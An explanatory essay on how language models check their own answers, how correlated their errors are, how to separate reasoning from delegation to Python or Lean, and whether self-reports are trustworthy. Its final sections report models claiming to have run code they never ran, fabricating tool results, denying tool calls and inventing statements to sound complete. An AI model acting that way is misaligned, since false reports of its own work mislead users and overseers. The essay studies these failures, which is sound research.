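*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models accept their own wrong answers. Six small open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a new conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own.

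Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. That is far from the independence the argument depends on, although misreading an image is different from choosing a wrong method.

A model's repeated answers can also agree and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a medical model gave the same answer in all eight samples on 59% of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

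Different models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random wrong choices. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

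Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often went to a different answer.

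*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two responses is better. These three were right 91% to 93% of the time. If two judges were each wrong on 8% of the pairs and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of them. Shared errors were 7.7 times as common as independence would predict, occurring on roughly 5% of the pairs. So when one of these judges was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time.

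Hossain and colleagues convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But judges also have to be accurate, and a majority of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

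These figures come from preference judgments, where the right answer can be debatable, and the three models' high accuracy leaves few errors to analyze. None of these studies reports conceptual and computational errors separately, so the share of misconceptions that solvers and checkers have in common is still unknown.

### Making a check different from the first attempt

Sampling the same check many times removes random lapses but not errors that the samples share. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-20B judge steps in solutions to difficult mathematical problems. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements was hardly better than a single judgement. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9, on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps.

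*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on competition proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing would score 50%.

The models often missed errors, either by repeating the flawed reasoning and approving it or by filling a gap in the proof with their own argument and not reporting the gap. One of the researchers' prompts uses this tendency to fill gaps. It asks the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

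With twelve prompts, gpt-oss-120B found nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while with the strictest single prompt it found 108. With prompts this strict, it also rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore built a milder combination of twelve checks, which accepts a proof if at least eight of them do. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. A model can evidently catch many errors that it misses when asked only in general terms to grade the proof.

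New evidence can help a model correct wrong answers when a general challenge doesn't. In *Unanimously Wrong*, the model changed none of 746 unanimous answers when told to play devil's advocate. When given documents that argued against its answer, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

Jin and colleagues developed a more useful check that needs no outside evidence. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. An early version caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

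### Training a verifier

Developers can also train a model specifically to check work, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their proof-writing model had tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Human experts gave proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for matching these scores. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s′*, the reward was

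1 − |s′ − s|

Judging a verifier only by its scores has a loophole, because it can give a flawed proof the right score while inventing a flaw that isn't there. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar failure. An untrained verifier correctly rejected a solution that gave 54 instead of 48, but its explanation ended, "Therefore, the final answer is actually correct." An evaluation that counted only verdicts would credit this verifier with catching the error.

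Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, which judged whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and whether they justified its score. The second model's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

They then trained the proof writer to assess its own proofs. The proof's quality made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails gets 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets 0. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets the full reward of 1.

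For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It used the reported flaws to write better proofs, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Human experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

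This is strong evidence that training can make self-verification useful, even for proofs with no final number to compare. But all 64 checks came from the same model, so one misconception could affect all of them. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed every check, but they don't report how often flawed proofs also passed every check.

### Finding the first wrong step

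A checker can correctly judge that a solution is wrong without finding the real mistake. Some benchmarks therefore test whether the checker can identify the first wrong step, as Tyen and colleagues did with PaLM 2's reasoning.

*Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, and human experts labelled all 1,860 steps. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 70.6% at finding the first error or recognizing that there was none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 53.5%. When the models judged every step instead of naming the first wrong one directly, Gemini's score rose to 66.1% and GPT-5's to 76.7%. The weakest checkers called almost every step correct.

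Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right when solving with the share it judged correctly when checking its own solutions. The second number was usually higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier. But a checker that approves every step will match the solver's score, because if 60% of the steps are right, 60% of its judgments will be correct. Beating that score only shows that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

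Errors by stronger models tend to be harder to find. In *Hard2Verify*, all three models caught errors most easily when the solver was Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same pattern. A checker that works well on today's solutions may therefore miss more of a better solver's errors.

Results from 2026 are better, though on different problems. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, and on 200 university-level problems. The model found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 72.3% of the olympiad problems and 75.0% of the university-level ones. These scores don't distinguish conceptual from computational errors. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for science and logic, separates computational errors from logical ones, where a conclusion doesn't follow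 from the available information.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and results already established, so it rejects both a wrong sum and a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. A language model can write the proof, but Lean's check doesn't depend on the model's judgement of it.

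Lean can't certify that the formal statement matches what its author meant, so even a perfect check of the proof won't catch a conceptual error in the translation. If a model translates the hall problem as "34 + 27 − 59 = 2", Lean will accept a proof because the equation is true, even though nothing in it refers to rows or seats. If the translation of the egg problem leaves out the minimum of 200, Lean can certify 157 as the smallest number above 1 that meets the remaining conditions.

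Wang and colleagues describe how a translation can go wrong by dropping an assumption, adding a condition or reversing an implication. Lean may also prove something broader than the step being checked. Suppose a written proof argues from A to B and then from B to C. A formal proof that A implies C doesn't show that either of those steps is valid.

Their system, FaithSieve, divides a proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and scores how faithful each translation is:

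faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

Each part is between 0 and 1. If a translation keeps only half of the premises but is otherwise perfect, it scores √0.5, or about 0.71. The system revises translations that score too low, and gives Lean's result less weight when the translation is doubtful.

With this system, GPT-5.4's accuracy at locating the first error rose from 72.3% to 81.4% on the olympiad problems and from 75.0% to 84.5% on the university ones. Some of the gain may come from dividing the proofs into smaller steps. A language model judges whether the translations are faithful, so it could misunderstand the problem in the same way as the model that wrote them. A person can guard against this by reading the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

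## Telling reasoning from delegation to a tool

Lean rejects a proof with an invalid step, but most tools that language models use don't check whether their input is correct. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program just as it runs a right one, so it doesn't catch mistakes in turning a problem into code.

A model delegates when it writes the steps of a calculation and an external executor, such as a Python interpreter, runs them. If a model with an interpreter answers 859 to the hall problem, it has probably chosen the right operations and written them as valid code, but we don't know whether it could have worked out 34 × 27 by itself. If it answers 2 instead, bad arithmetic can't be the reason. Delegation is therefore useful to researchers as well as users, because it approximates the perfect-execution test.

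### Programs in place of worked steps

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced this idea at almost the same time. Both papers mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Their prompts put a few worked examples before each question, as in chain-of-thought prompting, but with the solutions written as short Python programs. For the hall, such a program would contain a line like "seats = rows * seats_per_row", and the model would never write the number 918.

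Gao and colleagues also made GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. The problems still require the same methods.

| How Codex answered | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program, run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Large numbers lowered accuracy by 42.5 points with chain of thought and by 10.8 points with programs. Gao and colleagues compared the written reasoning for 25 questions in both versions and found it nearly identical in 16, so Codex's errors were mostly in the arithmetic. But Python handles seven-digit numbers correctly, so arithmetic can't explain the programs' 10.8-point drop. The large numbers seem to have made some problems harder to set up, too.

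To test whether the improvement comes from the interpreter or from writing code, Gao and colleagues had Codex write a program and then give the program's answer itself. It got 23.2% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the programs. The comparison isn't decisive, because the programs contain no intermediate values and Codex couldn't write down its working. It had to go straight from the code to the final number, much as it did when it answered without any steps and got 19.7%.

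Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the chain of thought in prose and having a calculator correct its equations. This raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while Codex reached 71.6% when it wrote programs instead. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the rigid software that applied the calculator, which failed to correct many of the calculations. If they are right, the small gain doesn't show that arithmetic was a minor problem.

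### One program, two executors

Giving a model a Python tool changes two things at once. The model reasons in code instead of prose, and Python does the calculations instead of the model. If the model scores higher with the tool than without it, either change could be responsible.

The net change in score also doesn't show how many answers a tool corrected and how many it spoiled. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that many of the problems a model solves with a tool are ones it can already solve with a chain of thought, and that the tool-calling procedure itself causes failures. A tool could therefore correct many wrong answers and still barely raise the score, because it spoils almost as many right ones.

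Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two changes by adding an intermediate condition. They compared three routes to an answer:

1. The model reasons in prose, with instructions not to use code.
2. The model writes a Python program, works through it in its own text, and gives the answer.
3. Python runs the program from route 2.

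Routes 1 and 2 differ in the form of the reasoning, but the model executes it in both. Routes 2 and 3 use the same program and differ only in what runs it. Unlike Codex in the earlier experiment, the models in route 2 could write out their working.

The test covered 40 tasks with checkable answers, including arithmetic, sorting, searching text, finding routes through networks and solving hard optimization problems. Six models each attempted 1,113 problems three times, giving 20,034 comparisons. None of the six was among the strongest models even when the study appeared.

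| Model | Prose | Code, simulated by the model | Same code, run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 23.6% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 20.5% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Codestral-2508 | 15.0% | 15.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1% | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 12.7% | 13.2% | 42.1% |
| All six | 17.21% | 17.37% | 48.84% |

Writing code instead of prose made almost no difference (a gap of 0.15 points, 95% CI −0.30 to 0.61). Having Python run the code added 31.47 points (CI 29.20 to 33.71), and this advantage grew as the problems got harder.

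Tong and colleagues also checked whether the prose contained anything useful that the code lacked. They had models translate their programs back into prose, then supplied either this translation or the original prose reasoning in separate attempts at the same problem. Overall, the two helped about equally, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 the translations were somewhat worse in every version of the test. With ten examples to guide the translation, its accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 56.5% with the original prose and 39.0% with neither. The paper also includes a proof that code is never worse than prose, but the proof assumes most of what is in question, namely that prose is code plus irrelevant variation in wording.

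### What running the code rescued

Because routes 2 and 3 share a program, we can sort every attempt by whether each executor got the right answer from it.

| | Python right | Python wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's simulation right | 15.76% | 1.61% | 17.37% |
| Model's simulation wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% | 82.63% |
| Total | 48.84% | 51.16% | 100% |

The simulation failed in 82.63% of attempts. Running the code in Python eliminated about 40% of these failures (33.08 percentage points). The other 60% or so (49.55 points) remained even with perfect execution of the code.

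Tong and colleagues express the advantage of running the code as

advantage = c × e − (1 − c) × r

where *c* is the share of programs that give the right answer when Python runs them, *e* is the share of those that the model simulates wrongly, and *r* is the share of the other programs for which the model still reaches the right answer. Here *c* is 48.84%, *e* is 67.7% and *r* is 3.1%, which gives 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 points. So even when these models had written a correct program, they got the right answer from it only about a third of the time. They almost never made up for a bad program while simulating it. The 3.1% may even be too generous, because a model can ignore its program and answer from the question.

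The 33.08 points look like computational errors, since the model simulated a correct program incorrectly. But for some tasks Python may have done more than execute the model's method. The interpreter came with scientific libraries, including PuLP, which solves optimization problems. A program can give PuLP a problem without containing any method for solving it, so a model that simulates this program has to come up with the method itself. The six hardest optimization tasks had the largest gain, from 16.8% to 69.7%, and they account for more than half of Python's total advantage.

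### Were the other failures conceptual?

It's tempting to call the 49.55 points that Python didn't rescue conceptual errors. Many of them probably weren't. Tong and colleagues sorted the failures that occurred when Python ran the code:

| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The program finished with a wrong answer | 70.43% |
| The program crashed while running | 11.55% |
| Python couldn't read the program | 9.34% |
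| The program ran out of time | 8.67% |

A missing bracket can stop a program whose method is correct. A program that runs out of time may also have a correct method that is too slow, which was the case for up to 31.80% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures. These percentages exclude programs that finished but returned something the scoring software couldn't read, such as a list where it expected a number. If the same proportions held for the 49.55 points, at most about 35 would be wrong answers from programs that ran properly.

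Some of those wrong answers are suspicious as well. On ten of the tasks, including sorting, no model solved a single problem by any method, even with Python. On four other simple tasks, such as selecting an item or finding a piece of text, the programs were right only 7.5% of the time. These 14 tasks account for 20.7 of the 51.16 points of failures with Python. Models that can write a program for a hard optimization problem can surely write one that sorts a list, so it's more likely that they misunderstood what form the answer should take, or that the scoring was too strict. Misreading the instructions might count as a conceptual error, but it wouldn't mean that the models can't sort.

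An interpreter also doesn't correct copying mistakes, which are computational errors. If a model writes "rows = 43" for a hall with 34 rows, Python will calculate with 43. Chen and colleagues read 198 wrong answers to numerical questions about financial reports, all from programs that Python had run. In 47%, the program had the right calculation but the wrong values, in 33% it had the right values but the wrong calculation, and in 15% both were wrong. The other 5% seemed to be right answers that the answer key had marked wrong. A wrong value can come from misunderstanding a table or from a copying mistake, and the program looks the same either way. The 49.55 points are therefore an upper limit on the share of attempts where Python exposed a conceptual error, and the true share is probably well below that.

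It's also unclear how far the result extends to stronger models. Tong and colleagues tried some on a set of 350 problems.

| Model | Prose | Code, simulated by the model | Same code, run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (43%) | 145 of 350 (41%) | 175 of 324 (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (53%) | 116 of 158 (73%) | 107 of 138 (78%) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 167 of 350 (48%) | 167 of 350 (48%) | 159 of 284 (56%) |

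Python still leads in each row, though by less than before. But the totals differ, apparently because the software couldn't read some responses. If we count the missing responses as wrong, Python's lead over simulation shrinks to 9 points for GPT-5.4 and disappears for the other two models. The comparison for Opus is especially unreliable because more than half of the responses are missing from both routes that use code.

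### A working program and no way to run it

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested newer models on a task where the method stays the same and only the amount of work grows. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data.

In the task, a hidden rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule is a sum of terms, where 1 + 1 = 0. Each term multiplies four digits of the row, so it equals 1 only if all four are 1. One of the four is a switch used only in that term, and the other three come from a group of 12 digits that all the terms share. The model gets the first *g* terms of the rule, along with 32 rows and their results, and has to find which three shared digits the next term uses. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

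In all 32 rows, the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off, so that

result = sum of the known terms + next term

A solver can compute the known terms for each row and compare their sum with the result. For example, if the known terms add up to 1 and the result is 0, the next term must be 1. The next term is 1 only when its three digits are all 1, so the solver looks for the digits that are 1 in every such row, which usually leaves only the three it needs.

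The number *g*, which Koplow and colleagues call the depth, determines how long this takes. In a typical row, about half of the known terms are switched on, so the 32 rows require evaluating roughly 240 terms at depth 15 and 4,080 at depth 255. A model that evaluates each term with 99.9% accuracy would get them all right 79% of the time at depth 15, but 2% at depth 255. These percentages are a rough guide because some errors would do no harm.

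Koplow and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6, both with high reasoning effort. These were strong models in 2026, though newer ones have since replaced them.

| Depth | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

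Four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Even if we count those as failures, Sol solved 88% with code and 1% without. Both models could find the answer without tools at depth 15, so they had a method that would also have worked at depth 255.

These figures come from an ordinary comparison with and without tools, so they have the weakness that Tong and colleagues pointed out. Koplow and colleagues therefore ran a control on two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-Thinking with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model first solved a problem at depth 31 by writing and running code. The researchers kept the whole exchange in the context, including the successful program and its output, then gave the model new rows for the next term and told it that it could no longer run code. The model could make a prediction and revise it up to three times.

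The 4B model was right 0.2% of the time at first and 0% after its revisions, and the 30B model stayed at 0.4%. Guessing would have been about as accurate. Each model had a program that had just worked and only had to apply it to new data. Shojaee and colleagues found something similar when they gave models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but in this control the model had written the program itself.

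This is good evidence that the two Qwen models had a method but failed to execute it. It also rules out the idea that tools help mainly by giving a model more turns to reconsider. The researchers didn't run the control on Sol or Opus, so for those models we have only the simpler comparison.

Running code also helped the 4B Qwen model correct its programs. At depth 127, a single run was often enough for the 30B model, but the 4B model needed several rounds of running its program, seeing the result or an error message, and fixing the code. This feedback is new outside information that a model doesn't have when it reviews its own work unaided.

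### More than a calculator

A model with an interpreter may choose a different method, rather than use the tool to carry out the same one more reliably. In the egg problem, someone working on paper might notice that 12 × 13 = 156 and look for a number one above a multiple of 156. A program can start at 200 and try every number until one leaves a remainder of 1 after division by both 12 and 13. It reaches 313 almost instantly, and the programmer doesn't need to work out that multiples of 156 are relevant.

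Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools help in large part because code can express some methods in far fewer tokens than prose. A loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write in Python, while checking the numbers one by one in prose would take many millions. For any limit on the length of a response, some methods fit only if the model can write them as code. Lin and Xu also prove that tools extend what a model can produce, but the proof relies on a black box whose random output the model can only guess without the tool, so it provides little evidence about ordinary mathematics.

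Researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to use Python while solving competition problems. They then gave it 512 very hard problems, with 256 attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved by the model with Python but not by plain Qwen3-8B, and only 1.8% were solved by the plain model but not by the one with Python.

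Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suits computation. Even on the least suitable problems, the model they tested did about 9% better with Python. If Python were only a calculator, it should have helped little there, because those problems depend on insight. In some solutions, the model first used mathematical reasoning to turn a problem into one that a search could settle. In others, it tested a guess. In one case, it worked out from a simple example that a constant might be √3, used code to check other cases, and then looked for an algebraic proof.

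The 9% gain is hard to interpret because the model with Python had extra training that the plain model didn't, and some of the gain may come from that training. The examples better support the narrower claim that a model can use an interpreter to explore a problem, not just to finish a calculation.

*From Proof to Program* (2025) describes a drawback of working this way. It tested models on 1,679 competition problems where Python helps but isn't enough for a full solution. Access to Python raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but the reasoning got worse. When judges compared solutions to the same problem, they preferred those from models without tools up to 41.5% more often. The models with tools tended to use a program's output in place of an argument, for instance by checking many cases when the problem called for a proof.

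Their remaining errors were also less often in arithmetic and more often in logic or unjustified assumptions. Part of this shift is unavoidable, because removing arithmetic errors raises the share of every other kind. The comparisons of reasoning are better evidence that the tool changed how the models worked. A right answer from a program that tries every case doesn't show that the model could have explained why the answer is right.

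### When the model and the tool disagree

Access to a tool also doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from it. In an example from *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model's own reasoning led to 18 and its program returned 17, which is correct, but the model answered 18.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions by open models that had learned to use Python through reinforcement learning. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and a tool's result, and in over half of those conflicts the model kept its own conclusion. For all four models and four sets of problems in a closer analysis, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the model wrote a correct program, got the correct answer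 back from the tool, and ignored it.

A model shouldn't always accept the tool's result, though, because its program may be wrong. Xu and colleagues estimate how far to trust a program from the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. If pᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position *i*, and the program has *n* tokens, then

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This average drops sharply if the model is very unsure at even a few points. When the confidence was above a threshold, the software prompted the model to trust the result, and otherwise to think again. This raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematical problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%.

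The opposite failure also occurs. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases where a model that uses tools to analyse images had the right answer before a tool gave it a wrong result. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). A final score with tools therefore depends on the quality of the programs, the model's unaided ability, and how well it chooses between their results and its own answer.

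### Is delegation a form of reasoning?

Some researchers regard writing the right program as reasoning. Chen and colleagues express this view in their subtitle with the phrase "disentangling computation from reasoning". On this view, the model reasons when it decides what to calculate, and the interpreter only does the calculation, just as an engineer still reasons when a computer solves the equations.

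Their experiments offer some support. When they replaced meaningful names in the programs, such as "interest_rate", with single letters, Codex's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. When Codex had to write the whole calculation as one equation instead of several steps, accuracy fell to 45.8%. Python runs all three versions equally well, so the extra errors must have arisen when Codex wrote the programs. The names and steps in a program seem to help a model work out what to do, much as a written chain of thought does.

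Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues instead that tools work around an ability the models lack. In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Asked how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly and used the same two numbers as a worked example, this time with the right result. Zhang concludes that models learn to describe procedures and to carry them out as separate skills, and that the network's design makes reliable execution impossible.

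The example shows that a correct description is weak evidence of correct execution, but the claim of impossibility goes too far. The models in Zhang's experiments were mostly older, and reasoning models have since carried out far longer calculations in text, such as o1's five-digit multiplications and Sol 5.6's solutions to the Boolean task at depth 15. The evidence supports a limit on the length of such calculations, which has increased as models have improved but still exists.

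The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who only wants to know how many seats the hall has can let Python multiply, and it hardly matters whether the model could have done so. But assessing what the model itself can do requires separating the program from its execution, and even then some programs reveal more than others. A program that multiplies rows by seats per row shows the method, while one that passes the problem to a solver or tries every possible answer shows that the model understood the question but not that it knew how to solve it.

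A model that can't do a calculation without Python has trouble noticing when a result is far off, so it may accept the output of a faulty program. Being able to estimate that 34 × 27 is about 900 would give it a reason to doubt an answer of 2, however that answer was produced.

### What a sound experiment needs

An experiment that aims to separate a model's reasoning from delegated work needs at least four controls:

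- The tools have to be verifiably off in the condition without tools. Telling a model not to use a calculator isn't enough, as Kreitner and colleagues recognized when they treated the scores of commercial models as upper bounds. Researchers can be surest when they run an open model on their own computers. With a commercial model, they can at least make sure that their request gives it no tools, as Koplow and colleagues did.
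- The numbers have to be fresh. If a problem was in the training data, a model may recall the answer without reasoning or calculating. GSM-Hard changes numbers in existing problems, and the Boolean task generates a new rule each time.
- The same program has to go to both executors, and the model has to be able to write out its working when it simulates the program. The researchers should also report crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers separately, and keep them in the totals.
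- The researchers need a log of every call and every result. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case where Gemini 3 Flash reported results without having called any tool, and only a log can reveal that. A log also shows when a tool returned 17 and the model answered 18.

The two conditions should also use the same model with the same training, unlike those in Lin and Xu's main comparison. Tong and colleagues came closest to meeting all of these requirements, but mostly with models weaker than the best available at the time. Nobody has published a comparison of this kind, with complete totals, for the strongest models of late 2026.

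## What a model says about how it reached an answer

Asking a model how it reached an answer is easier than setting up those controls, but its reply doesn't settle the question. Suppose it answers 859 to the hall problem. When asked how it got there, it might reply that it did the multiplication, remembered the answer, or ran a line of Python. It produces that reply like any other text, one token at a time. If it wrote out its steps or called a tool, it can draw on the record in its input. If it worked out 918 in a single forward pass, the text contains only the number, and the explanation most likely to follow is the one a person would give.

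### Code that never ran

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user pointed out that a result was wrong, o3 tended to make excuses, such as having miscopied the number, instead of admitting that it hadn't run any code. People held some of the conversations, and another language model, instructed to probe o3, held many more. Transluce was looking for this behavior, so the 71 transcripts don't show how common it was in ordinary use.

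The software around a model can contribute to false claims of tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined how often 13 models fabricated tool use in runs with a wrong result. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The study's software didn't make the models stop after writing a tool request. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 wrong runs without a tool call, the model wrote a request and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer without running the request, so the answer stated the result the model expected. With a different interface, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5% of its runs instead of 61%.

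A model can also answer as if a tool had returned a usable result when it hadn't. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances with tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model never misled the user. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the responses were misleading. In those responses, the model either presented something as the value, sometimes the unusable text itself, or gave a false reason for withholding the value.

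Across all eight types of failure, 14.1% of responses were misleading. This fell to 0.9% when one extra sentence in the prompt required the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. That statement is also a self-report, and it was accurate more than 99% of the time. But it described a tool result in the model's input, which is much easier to report on than the model's own internal processing.

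Newer models still invent things. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 accurately tabulated a set of result files and, in the same tone, made three unsupported claims about the research, including one about what a script did. After the user checked the source documents, the model said it had invented statements "to sound complete". The documents are good evidence that the claims were wrong, but the model's explanation of why it made them is another self-report.

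Models can also deny tool calls they made. A developer's forum post, *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, reports that the model requested one tool, then claimed it had requested another and that the software had mixed them up. This is a single anecdote, but the developer could investigate it because the software had received the model's actual request.

Even a real tool call doesn't prove that the tool produced the answer. OpenAI found a deceptive behavior in GPT-5.1 Thinking that it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", and it tests newer models for the same behavior. The name suggests that the model called the calculator for some reason other than to calculate.

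### Adding 36 and 59

No log can show what happens within a forward pass, so researchers at Anthropic examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They traced which features, or recognizable patterns in the activations, led to the answer.

Researchers found that the model used two pathways to add 36 and 59. One worked with rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other handled the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which favored answers ending in 5. Together, the pathways gave 95.

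The last-digit feature was also active in very different texts, such as a journal citation in which the model had to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the feature helps determine the digit the model writes.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it justifies the answer. But when the researchers traced how Claude had produced the answer in that conversation, they found the two pathways again.

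They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add through a separate process, so the two may not match. The tracing method misses some of the network's activity and can't rule out other calculations, but it provides no evidence for Claude's claim about carrying. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another unfamiliar method in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds using circular representations of numbers, a little like the hours on a clock face.

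### Are the written steps the real working?

If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, that text would have been part of the input to its answer. Written steps are therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterward, but a model could still write steps that it doesn't use.

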